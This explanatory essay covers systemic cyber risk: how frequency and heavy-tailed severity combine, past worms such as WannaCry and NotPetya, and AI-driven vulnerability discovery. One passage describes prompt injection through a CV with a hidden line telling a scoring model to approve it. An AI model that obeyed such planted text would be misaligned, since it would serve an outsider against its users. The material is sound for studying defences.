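# How AI automation could change the frequency and severity of systemic cyber events

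## What is a systemic cyber event, and how do frequency and severity combine?

A systemic cyber event is a single attack, flaw or failure that harms many organisations at once, either because they share a piece of technology or because the damage spreads from one to the next. The usual example is NotPetya, destructive software that reached international corporations in June 2017 through Ukrainian tax-preparation software. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of $10 billion for the damage. Most cyber incidents are not systemic. For example, a criminal group locks one company's files, the company pays or restores its backups, and few outsiders notice.

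Artificial intelligence could affect both kinds. AI models can now find flaws in software, help programmers fix them, write code that exploits them, and run large parts of an attack with little human direction. AI could therefore make systemic events more common, make the worst ones worse, or help defenders keep them small. People often confuse these claims, and to separate them we need to define a systemic event and calculate how frequency and severity combine.

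Forscey and colleagues point out that no definition of systemic cyber risk is generally accepted, partly because each institution has a different system in mind. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency focuses on national functions such as water supply and elections. The European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system, focuses on financial incidents that could hurt the wider economy. Many insurers call a risk systemic when they think nobody could insure it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which interrupted fuel supply on the US East Coast, might count as systemic under the US agency's definition but not the insurers', since most of the losses fell on businesses downstream that probably had no cover for them. In reports published in 2017 and 2019 respectively, the Swiss Re Institute and the EastWest Institute said that no systemic cyber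 event had happened yet.

The insurer Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events* uses a broader test, close to the definition above. It covers an incident that "impacts multiple entities in a single act", often through a single point of failure, meaning a shared technology whose failure disrupts many organisations. Such an event can still be small, so size needs its own scale. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body, grades systemic events from category one, which starts at £100 million in losses, to category five, above £5 billion, according to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*. Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* reports that the Centre counts lost business, data restoration, incident response, extortion payments and downstream losses, but leaves out fines, legal liability and harm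 to individuals.

### Routes from one cause to many victims

One route to a systemic cyber event is a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. Its reach therefore depends on how many vulnerable machines it can find and how fast. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm exploited a flaw in Windows and compromised over 230,000 computer systems within a day, according to Forscey and colleagues.

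A flaw or compromise in shared software can also cause a systemic cyber event. Every victim already runs the affected software, so the attack doesn't have to spread from one to another. In 2021, a ransomware group used a flaw in Kaseya's popular IT management tool to infect between 800 and 1,500 businesses in one attack.

Another kind of systemic event is the failure of a shared service, which may involve no attacker. On October 4, 2021, a mistaken command during routine maintenance disconnected all of Facebook's data centres, and a bug in the system that should have blocked the command let it through. Billions of users lost access for six hours. The outage of July 2024, which began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, is another example. *Decision-Making Frameworks for Network Resilience* (2023, since revised) treats it as a service outage and lists it with WannaCry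 and NotPetya as an example of systemic cyber risk.

Real events mix these routes. NotPetya, for example, started with compromised tax software and then spread as a worm. The distinction still matters because the damage grows differently. A flaw in shared software can hurt only the organisations that run that software and those that depend on them, while a worm can keep spreading until it runs out of reachable machines or somebody stops it.

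Researchers use these terms differently. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, reserve "systemic" for losses that spread between connected firms or arise from their strategic interaction, and call losses from a common weakness "systematic". They describe the spread between firms as contagion. Forscey and colleagues call that spread a "chain reaction" and use "contagion" for identical copies of a component failing together. The broad definition of a systemic cyber event covers all these cases.

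Whether a human intended the harm also matters. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a population of AI systems built on one underlying model. An accident, such as a bad update, hits that population at an unplanned time, while an attacker chooses the time and the target. The attacker will prefer to attack the shared component if the payoff grows with the number of users but the cost of the attack does not. The paper's parameters are illustrative, and the result depends on the assumption about costs, which is plausible for widely used software.

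### Flaws, repairs and AI agents

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability. A patch fixes a vulnerability. Patch deployment means installing the patch on the machines that need it, which often takes much longer than writing it.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch when someone finds or uses it, though definitions vary. The entry *zero day attack* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, requires only that the flaw be previously unknown, and CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three common meanings of "zero day exploit" alone. An N-day is a vulnerability that is public and usually patched, but still present on machines whose owners have not updated them. Under the definition in TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability*, a zero-day becomes an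 N-day once it is made public, whether or not a patch is ready.

Log4j shows why it matters that installing a patch can take much longer than writing one. This small software utility sits inside millions of devices, perhaps billions, and in November 2021 researchers in China disclosed a flaw in it that could give an attacker total control of a machine. Volunteer programmers took two weeks to release a patch, by which time attacks had begun, and two more patches had to follow. Many organisations then struggled to find Log4j because it was buried under layers of other software. Forscey and colleagues cite experts who expected the clean-up to take years. One of Chubb's insurance policy terms allows for this kind of delay by giving full cover on unpatched software for 45 days, after which the customer gradually bears more of the loss.

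An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account, over many steps. The term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a working definition in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* of a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user.

AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text planted in what a model reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a researcher at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so. Older attacks that hide commands in data can be fully prevented because a database can keep the two strictly apart.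 A language model processes everything as one stream of text, and David C doubts that there will ever be a complete fix. The harm may be limited to a bad answer if the target is a chatbot, but an outsider who hijacks an agent may gain the use of whatever tools it has.

### Events per year and loss per event

Insurers have a standard way to combine how often losses happen with how large they are. Let N be the number of events in a year and Y₁, Y₂ and so on the loss from each. The year's total is

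S = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N.

If the losses all come from the same distribution, independently of one another and of how many there are, the expected total is simply the expected number times the average size:

E[S] = E[N] × E[Y].

Expected yearly loss is the number of events per year multiplied by their average severity, so a hundred events a year at an average of $3 million give an expected loss of $300 million. Security managers also separate frequency from severity when they assess risk to a single organisation. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026) builds on FAIR, a framework that expresses risk in terms of the frequency and monetary impact of loss events.

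Cyber risks can violate the assumption that failures are independent. Peters and Eian describe a business process that needs four working machines and keeps two in reserve, so it stops only if at least three of the six fail. Suppose each machine has a 1% chance of failing in a given period. If the failures are independent, the process stops about once in 51,000 periods. If all six machines share one flaw and always fail together, the backups don't help, and the process stops once in 100 periods.

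Insurers face the same problem across their customers and call it accumulation. One cause produces losses at many insured organisations, so the losses do not average out. Insurers can partly address this by counting causes instead of claims. Five hundred claims from one software flaw then count as one event with a large loss, and treating separate events as independent is more reasonable than treating separate claims that way.

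Events can also cluster, and Awiszus and colleagues describe two ways to model this. In a Cox process, the yearly rate of events is itself random and varies with shared conditions. Their examples include the discovery of exploits in common software and progress in attack tools, which AI could most obviously affect. In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as when one infection leads to the next. Frequency and severity may also be correlated. Awiszus and colleagues cite work by Sun, Xu and Zhao, who found that firms with more hacking breaches tended to have worse ones, perhaps because weak defences cause both. If AI changes frequency and severity together, multiplying their separately estimated averages will give the wrong total.

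### What a heavy tail does to averages

With many everyday quantities, an average over a decent sample is a good guide to the next one. Cyber losses are different. They have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total. A simple description of such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the yearly rate of events larger than x is

λ(m/x)^α, for x at or above m.

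Here m is the smallest loss counted and λ (lambda) is the number of events per year of at least that size. The exponent α (alpha) is the tail index, which measures how quickly large losses become rarer as their size increases. Events ten times as large are ten times as rare when α = 1 and a hundred times as rare when α = 2, so a lower index means more extreme events.

The average loss is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Real losses are finite, but when α is 1 or below, the average of recorded losses will tend to climb as the record lengthens and includes larger events. Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) fitted an α of 0.7 to thefts of personal data with more than 70,000 victims, though it measured size in victims, not dollars. If α is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so the usual margins of error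 around an average mean little.

Using one α for losses of every size is a simplification. Awiszus and colleagues describe research by Eling and Wirfs in which small and large cyber losses followed different distributions, and only losses above some threshold followed a Pareto-type curve. The formula therefore works best for large events.

### A worked example

This example uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, not estimates. If there are 100 events a year that each cause a loss of at least $1 million, and α = 1.5, the average loss is three times the minimum, or $3 million, and the expected yearly loss is $300 million. Events above $1 billion, or 1,000 times the minimum, happen about once in 316 years.

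Doubling λ doubles both the expected yearly loss and the rate of billion-dollar events. Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.2 while keeping λ at 100 also doubles the expected yearly loss, because the average loss rises from 3m to 6m, but it increases the rate of billion-dollar events about eightfold.

| | Expected yearly loss | Events above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (λ = 100, α = 1.5) | $300 million | one in 316 years |
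| λ doubles to 200 | $600 million | one in 158 years |
| α falls to 1.2 | $600 million | one in 40 years |
| α = 1.5, every loss capped at $1 billion | $294 million | none |
| α = 1.2, every loss capped at $1 billion | $474 million | none |

The last two rows suppose that defenders can stop any event from costing more than $1 billion. With a cap at c, the average loss becomes

m + (m/(α − 1)) × [1 − (m/c)^(α − 1)].

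The cap lowers the average by about 2% at α = 1.5, which is barely noticeable in the yearly budget, but by about 21% at α = 1.2, where the tail is heavier. The ability to stop the largest events is worth far more when the tail is heavy, so if AI is making the tail heavier, it is also making that ability more valuable.

A short record can hide how much rare, large events contribute to expected loss. At α = 1.2, with no cap on losses, events above $1 billion supply a quarter of the expected loss, yet the chance of seeing none of them in ten years is about 78%. An average over those ten years would probably be too low, with no sign of the error in the data. The median loss also reveals little about the largest events. When α falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the average loss doubles, while the median rises only from about $1.6 million to $1.8 million.

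Expected yearly loss can also mislead by staying the same while very large events become more frequent. Suppose α falls to 1.2 while better defences halve the number of events. The expected loss stays at $300 million, but billion-dollar events become four times as frequent. An insurer with thin reserves, or a government that has to deal with the consequences, would not consider the two situations equal.

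### Three hypotheses about AI

The frequency hypothesis is that AI raises λ by making attacks cheaper and letting more people carry them out, so that events of every size become more common by the same factor. Trevor Jones of the consultancy West Monroe has a similar view of the near term in Insurance Business' *How Anthropic's Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears*, a report on the effects of Anthropic's AI model Mythos. He expects claims to become more frequent before they become more severe, because more vulnerabilities mean more entry points.

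In the formula, a general rise in the cost of events has the same effect as a higher λ. If every event became twice as expensive and α stayed at 1.5, the number of events above any fixed large size would rise by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Costs may already be rising in this way for reasons other than AI. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, cite partial data in which the median yearly loss from cyber incidents rose about 15-fold in 15 years, while the average among the costliest tenth rose almost fivefold from 2008 to 2024. A falling tail index would barely change the median, so it cannot be the main explanation for this pattern.

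Under the tail hypothesis, AI lowers α, which makes large events more common relative to small ones. This could happen, for instance, because worms spread further before anyone reacts or because more organisations come to depend on the same few AI systems. In the worked example, when α drops to 1.2, events above $10 million become twice as frequent, those above $100 million four times, those above $1 billion eight times and those above $10 billion sixteen times. Under the frequency hypothesis, the multiplier is the same at every size. Enough data on large events would distinguish the two hypotheses, but the existing data include few such events.

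In *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one* (2026), Richard Ford, an executive at the cyber-risk modelling company CyberCube, emphasises accumulation, meaning many losses from one cause. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports more doubt among analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, who expect AI to raise both frequency and severity but argue that AI alone does not create the kinds of single point of failure that usually matter in catastrophe modelling.

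Under the cap hypothesis, defenders use AI to limit how large any one event can grow. They might detect an attack sooner, isolate the affected machines or restore service faster. This would cut off the far end of the severity distribution without changing the number of events, though in practice the limit would be inexact and would sometimes fail. Defence can also help in other ways. Repairing flaws before attackers reach them would lower λ, and replacing software that everyone shares with a wider mix might raise α.

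All of these can be true at once. If λ is 200, α is 1.2 and the cap is $1 billion, the expected yearly loss is about $949 million, more than three times the starting figure. Events large enough to hit the cap happen about once in 20 years. Defenders would have limited the worst events but would still be much worse off than before. Without the cap, the expected loss would be $1.2 billion a year.

### When many attacks count as one event

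Estimates of frequency and severity depend on what counts as one event, and record keepers define this differently. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) allows an event to be "a single or cumulative unauthorized effort", so a long campaign can be one entry. In April 2025 ransomware hit two British retailers, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, and one attacker claimed responsibility for both attacks. National Technology News' *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event* reported that the Cyber Monitoring Centre treated them as a single Category 2 systemic event with a total cost of £270 million to £440 million. Counting the attacks separately would have produced two smaller events.

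The number of events and the number of victims can move in opposite directions. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger) recorded 211 cyber operations against EU targets in 2024 and 179 in 2025, a fall of 15%, while the number of targets rose from 357 to 388. The average rose from about 1.7 targets per operation to about 2.2, which fits the paper's observation that attackers increasingly go after suppliers and digital providers.

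Suppose 1,000 companies lose $1 million each. Recording the losses as separate events adds 1,000 events at the bottom of the scale and raises λ, while recording them as one event adds a single $1 billion loss and lowers the estimate of α. The recording rule therefore determines whether the same losses support the frequency hypothesis or the tail hypothesis.

AI makes the choice harder. If a criminal directs a set of AI agents against 1,000 companies and gets into each through a different flaw, the attack is one cumulative effort under the University of Maryland's definition. It is much less clear that it is a single act under Chubb's, since the victims may have nothing in common except the attacker.

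## How costly have past events been, and what kept them from being worse?

Much of the statistical research on cyber losses uses lists of data breaches, in which somebody steals or exposes personal records. A breach usually involves one organisation, so these lists are only indirect evidence about systemic events. But they cover thousands of incidents, enough to estimate a tail index. The record of systemic events is far shorter, and accidents determined the outcome of several.

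### Have large breaches become larger?

The tail index (α) of 0.7 in Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* comes from a list of 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008. The incident rate (λ) rose substantially until July 2006 and then levelled off, while the distribution of incident sizes, and so α, stayed the same. The paper also shows that when α is below 1, the total number of stolen records grows faster than in proportion to time, even if incidents arrive at a constant rate. At α = 0.7, doubling the period multiplies the total by about 2.7, so an accelerating total is weak evidence that attackers are getting better.

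*Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found no trend in size or frequency among 2,253 US breaches that became public between 2005 and September 2015. This held for malicious breaches, for negligent ones such as lost laptops, and for breaches of at least 500,000 records. The paper also showed that heavy-tailed breach sizes can easily produce a large yearly rise without any underlying trend. The security company Symantec had reported a 493% rise in exposed records from 2012 to 2013, or 282% after a correction to one large breach. In breaches simulated from the paper's model, which contains no trend, a 282% rise appeared in 17.6% of year-to-year changes.

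Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, disagreed about size. They studied 619 breaches worldwide of more than 50,000 records each, from 2007 to April 2015. The frequency barely changed, but α fell from 0.57 to 0.37. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, then used US data up to September 2017 and separated hacks by outsiders from lost devices, accidental disclosure and theft by insiders. Only hacks had become worse. The α for hacks fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. The frequency of hacks of more than 10,000 records grew by about 8% a year, and that of hacks of more than a million records grew by about 19% a year. If only λ had risen, both would have grown at the same rate.

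The studies disagree partly because they cover different categories of breach and different dates. Edwards and colleagues grouped hacks with insider theft and card fraud, and hacks made up 469 of their 781 malicious breaches. Their largest breach involved 130 million records, while the 2019 dataset includes one of three billion. The later result is probably the better guide for hacks, but it rests on just 88 hacks of more than a million records in almost 13 years. The shape of the tail is also uncertain. A Pareto distribution with an upper limit and a log-normal distribution, whose tail thins gradually, fit the recent hacks about equally well but imply different odds for events larger than any in the data.

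All of this happened before AI models could help much with hacking. If α in breach data has kept falling since then, that alone would not show that AI was the cause.

### From stolen records to dollars

The cost of a breach grows more slowly than the number of records stolen. If cost is proportional to records raised to the power β, a tail index of α for records becomes α/β for dollars. Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates of β: 0.76, which Jacobs found for moderate breaches, and 0.3, which Romanosky found in data that included large ones. With α at 0.35, the index for dollars is about 0.46 using Jacobs's estimate and 1.17 using Romanosky's. An index of 1 or less implies an infinite average cost, so whether the average is finite depends on β, which both researchers estimated from private data.

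Studies that measure financial losses directly also disagree about whether the average loss is finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites work by Eling and Wirfs and by Eling and Schnell that puts the tail index of cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, which implies an infinite mean. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found an infinite mean in most distributions of losses from 2008 to 2020, whatever the business sector, which could make the risk uninsurable. By contrast, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) found a finite average in complaints to the French Gendarmerie, a national police force. Police complaints and commercial databases probably cover different victims, since people and small firms may report losses to the police that no commercial database would pick up.

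The evidence for a heavier tail is weaker for dollar losses than for records breached. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) corrected three databases for late reporting and found that the number of malicious events had grown exponentially over two decades. An earlier draft reported that tail risk was increasing for non-monetary losses, such as the number of records breached, but not for monetary losses. One possible reason is that companies have become better at limiting the cost of a breach. Typical losses can still rise while the tail index α doesn't change, as data cited by Pain and Romanosky suggest. So the dollar evidence from before capable AI fits a rise in the frequency of events, and perhaps in their typical cost, better than a fall in α.

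### What the records leave out

Many incidents never reach a database. Edwards and colleagues mention informal surveys in which 60% to 89% of security incidents went unreported. Other incidents are recorded late. In one database that Wheatley and colleagues checked for their 2019 paper, incidents submitted before 2010 had happened, on average, about 550 days before they were submitted. The last year or two of a dataset will therefore tend to look quieter than it was, which makes it harder to tell whether AI has recently made incidents more common.

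Another problem is that almost 40% of the events in the 2015 study by Wheatley and colleagues had no known size. This does little harm if those events were small. But at α = 0.7, the largest event is expected to be about 43% as big as all the others combined, so leaving out one very large event can distort a total more than leaving out thousands of small breaches.

Cost figures are even less reliable. Edwards and colleagues forecast three years of US breaches and estimated their cost with two published models. One gave $4 billion to $20 billion and the other $9 billion to $179 billion. The figures for older worms are close to useless. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, describes a US House hearing in November 2003 at which estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.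 The researcher Tom Johansmeyer puts SoBig at $65 billion in a list of major cyberattacks, for which he deliberately used the highest public figure for each attack. Johansmeyer and the GovAI researchers all distrust these numbers.

Loss records also leave out near misses. Wheatley and colleagues (2019) compare this with nuclear safety, where engineers study accidents that almost happened. In 2011, the tsunami that led to disaster at Fukushima Daiichi also struck nearby Fukushima Daini, which happened to keep one external power line. A database of losses would not show how close Daini came to disaster. Similarly, loss records include what WannaCry cost, but not what it would have cost if nobody had found its off switch.

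### Four events and what limited them

The SQL Slammer worm infected more than 75,000 machines in 2003 without any action by users. The harm came from the volume of network traffic it produced, as it carried no code to damage the machines themselves. The ILOVEYOU worm, which spread by email in 2000, infected about 50 million machines within ten days and corrupted documents. Halstead and Righetti found no credible cost estimate for any worm of that period.

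WannaCry spread automatically and encrypted files on the machines it infected. It used an exploit developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked in April 2017 by a group called the Shadow Brokers. In May the worm infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours. It had a kill switch, apparently by mistake. It checked whether a gibberish web address was live and stopped encrypting if it was. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address for a small fee, and the damage slowed sharply. North Korea apparently released WannaCry to raise money, but the Bitcoin addresses in it received only about $250,000.

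NotPetya followed in June and used the same leaked exploit. Its makers aimed it at Ukraine, where about three-quarters of its estimated 670,000 infections occurred. According to a Ukrainian official, it wiped a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond recovery. It got into the shipping company Maersk through one computer in its Ukrainian operation that had the compromised tax software, and it nearly wiped all of Maersk's data. One backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had hit the area shortly before. Nobody switched NotPetya off, and its makers' choice of target seems to have done the most to contain it.

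Many potential victims were already protected because Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March 2017, about two months before WannaCry and more than three months before NotPetya.

The $10 billion estimate of NotPetya's cost has better support than most. Crosignani and colleagues (2023) added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine, then compared those companies' customers with similar firms and found another $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. Leaving out governments and all Ukrainian companies makes this total too low, but it is also inflated by sales that moved to competitors or were only delayed. Halstead and Righetti instead started from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of GDP, adjusted for national income and infections elsewhere, and got only $2.6 billion. They trust this result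 less and settle on roughly $10 billion.

The $1 billion estimate of WannaCry's cost is little more than an educated guess. Halstead and Righetti reached it by scaling up an estimate of £6 million for the cost to English hospitals and specialist clinics. Scaling published health-service estimates by their share of the budget instead gives between $4.4 billion and $68 billion. For an upper bound, Halstead and Righetti assumed that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000 (their rounded totals imply nearer $15,000), which gives $4 billion. They consider $1 billion to $4 billion credible.

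The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows that an event can reach this scale without an attacker. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* cites the analytics firm Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion, which is above the range for WannaCry and about half the figure for NotPetya. A faulty update can directly disable only the machines that receive it, and the cost then depends on how quickly their owners restore them. The article groups the failure with three attacks since May 2023, on MOVEit, Change Healthcare and CDK, and reports that cyber catastrophes have become smaller but seemingly more frequent, though four events are too few to establish a trend.

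### What if WannaCry had kept spreading?

Before the kill switch took effect, the number of WannaCry infections was doubling about every 1.2 hours. Halstead and Righetti first suppose that this simply continues. If t is the number of extra hours, the number of infected machines is

I(t) = 230,000 × 2^(t/1.2).

The scenario also assumes that nobody had installed the patch, which leaves about 400 million Windows machines vulnerable, and that damage rises in proportion to infections.

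| Extra hours of spread | Infected machines | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230,000 | $2 billion |
| 4 | 2 million | $21 billion |
| 8 | 24 million | $210 billion |
| 12 | 248 million | $2.2 trillion |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion |

By the thirteenth hour, the formula gives more infections than there were vulnerable machines. The doubling time also can't have held for the whole outbreak. Seven hours at that pace allow just under six doublings, so the worm must have started on about 4,000 machines or spread faster at first. Halstead and Righetti call the model simple and unreliable, and think its upper estimates are much too high.

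One correction concerns the shape of the growth. Early in an outbreak, nearly every vulnerable machine that a worm finds is a new victim. Later, more and more of them already have the infection, so each infected machine produces fewer new ones. The standard equation for this is

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/K),

where K is the number of vulnerable machines and r is the initial growth rate, here about 0.58 per hour. The result is an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially, is steepest when half the machines have the infection, and then flattens. With K at 400 million, the curve reaches about 22 million infections after eight extra hours, hardly fewer than constant doubling would give. After 13 hours it reaches about half of the vulnerable machines instead of all of them, and it needs nearly four more hours to reach 90%.

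The S-curve alone would therefore have delayed infections without preventing many. It matters mostly because it gives defenders more time to disconnect machines and install patches during the attack. Halstead and Righetti expect a substantial slowdown once a third to a half of vulnerable machines are infected. They conclude that damage above $200 billion is less plausible than the simple model implies.

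Beyond some point, damage also grows more slowly than the number of infections. A company may have to shut down after losing 10% of its computers, in which case losing the other 90% adds much less damage. Cleaning 100 million machines need not cost a hundred times as much as cleaning one million, because the same methods work for both. Halstead and Righetti think this makes damage above $100 billion less plausible, though they describe this as a subjective guess.

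They also extrapolated from NotPetya to the whole world. If it had cost 0.5% of global GDP, the share the minister said it cost Ukraine, the loss would have been $408 billion. If it had destroyed 5% of the world's two billion computers, they estimated that replacing them at $500 each would have cost $25 billion, though those inputs multiply to $50 billion. This second estimate leaves out lost business, so it understates the total cost. Both estimates rely on claims by Ukrainian officials that nobody has been able to verify.

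### The Lloyd's scenarios

In 2019, the insurance market Lloyd's published its own worst-case scenarios, which involve an imaginary worm called Bashe. An employee opens a malicious email attachment, and the worm encrypts machines across the company's network and emails itself to everyone in the victims' address books. The most severe version, X1, also deletes backups. Halstead and Righetti summarise three versions and infer the numbers of machines for two of them, S2 and X1.

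| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices with a targeted operating system | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Machines encrypted | 30 million | 60 million | 73 million |
| Direct losses | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect losses | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

Ransom payments are a tiny part of these totals. In S1 they come to about $1 billion, compared with $50 billion in lost productivity and consumption.

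S1 is the closest match to a worst-case WannaCry. It reaches about as many machines as the simple model after eight extra hours, but with less than half the damage, because the cost per machine is about $2,800 in S1 and nearly $9,000 in the simple model. Lloyd's may have underestimated the spread. It assumes that the median affected company loses about 15% of its machines and that no company loses more than about 40%. WannaCry infected 90% of the systems at the telecoms company Telefónica, and it could spread without anyone opening an email.

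Halstead and Righetti put the cost of worst-case versions of the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks at about $100 billion. Their estimate rests on a judgement about which extrapolations to discount, and the Lloyd's figures are assumptions about an imaginary attack, so the rough agreement between them is limited support for the estimate. The evidence makes losses in the trillions look implausible and suggests that NotPetya was well short of the maximum, but it is too weak to distinguish a worst case of $60 billion from one of $150 billion.

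Defences have improved since then. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern security software can recognise a worm by its behaviour, such as one machine suddenly contacting many others. A worm would now have to be more sophisticated to do the same damage. Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for the damage from an attack today, which they later use to estimate how much AI adds to the risk.

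### Why lone hackers stopped releasing major worms

Thirteen of the 17 worms on Johansmeyer's list appeared between 1999 and 2004, and individual hackers probably launched eight of those. Organised groups or states were behind all four later worms: Storm Worm, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya.

The list may exaggerate the decline. It includes only worms whose damage some public source put above $800 million, and many of the early estimates came from consultancies that may have had an interest in large numbers. If those consultancies inflated costs more in 2003 than analysts did later, the list includes too many early worms. Halstead and Righetti found no reason to think the bias had changed over time. Several of the early worms also infected millions of machines, which supports their view.

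Better defences explain much of the change. Most early worms travelled by email, and in 2003 Microsoft introduced a filter that was blocking more than 90% of spam a year later. That year it also began releasing patches on a regular schedule, explicitly because of worms. In 2004 it turned updates on by default in Windows XP, and the share of users with an up-to-date system rose from 5% to 90%.

As a result, worms became harder to build. Calleja and colleagues (2018) estimated that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks of work and Sasser, a worm from 2004, two person-months. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya each needed at least a person-year of state-level skill. The hardest part is what they call an elite exploit, which needs no user action, gives a remote attacker high privileges and works on widely used software. They estimate that developing one costs between $100,000 and $10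 million, while a lone professional hacker might have $10,000 to spend on an attack. WannaCry and NotPetya appeared only after the Shadow Brokers had released such exploits for free.

Worms also attract more attention than criminal groups want. The Ukrainian gang behind Conficker infected about ten million machines in 2008 and then hardly used them, because the worm had become so notorious. Extorting a few rich victims is also easier than negotiating with thousands of small ones. Fear of prosecution does less to deter people who want to cause destruction or show off. Halstead and Righetti think it very likely that at least one lone hacker would release a destructive worm if able to.

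AI could most directly reverse the rise in the skill and cost required to develop exploits. A model that writes elite exploits would give individuals what only well-funded teams can now produce. AI could also weaken the protection from patching, because automatic updates do nothing against a zero-day, and it could help attackers avoid mistakes like those that limited WannaCry. Email filters, behavioural detection and criminals' preference for selected victims would remain, though AI might affect those as well.

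The 2017 leak of the NSA's hacking tools is evidence that getting exploits is not the only barrier to building a major worm. Anyone could download the tools, yet no lone hacker built a major worm with them. Halstead and Righetti reply that patches closed this opportunity after only about three months. Even so, they estimate that a lone professional who already has an elite exploit has only about an 8% chance of completing the rest of the work within a year. An AI model would probably have to help with that work too before worms built by individuals became common again.

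## Does AI discovery of software flaws help attackers or use up the flaws?

AI could make exploits cheap enough for lone hackers, but developers can run the same models on their own code. If developers find the flaws first and repair them, attackers will have fewer left to use. But if software contains too many flaws for repairs to make much difference, AI discovery mainly helps attackers, who need only a few useful ones.

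### How an AI agent searches code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looks for software flaws. An agent works on an isolated computer holding a program and its source code. It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats this until it can demonstrate a flaw or stops without finding one. Many agents work in parallel, each on a different file so that they don't keep finding the same flaw. The agents start with the files most likely to contain a flaw, such as those that process data from the internet. A final agent discards reports that are wrong or trivial.

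AI models raise far fewer false alarms when they can run tests. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models such as GPT-4 only read the browser's code and raised too many false alarms to be practical. An agent that can run the code can test its guesses and discard those that fail. This works best for memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't, because standard tools detect the violation automatically. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Logic flaws, such as a login page that admits someone without a password, are harder to confirm because nothing visibly breaks.

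Even a real flaw may be of little use to an attacker. One of the agents found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. Attackers often need more than one flaw to get past the surrounding defences. Firefox, for example, runs each website's code in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the machine. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take control inside the sandbox and another to get out. Mozilla assumes that attackers could exploit any serious memory flaw with enough effort, so it normally spends its time finding and fixing more of them rather than building exploits to see which are usable.

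### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

AI models' success rate on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). TechInformed's *anthropic adds ai vulnerability scanning to claude code* reported that by February 2026 Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The model also found 22 security flaws in Firefox, 14 of them high-severity, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

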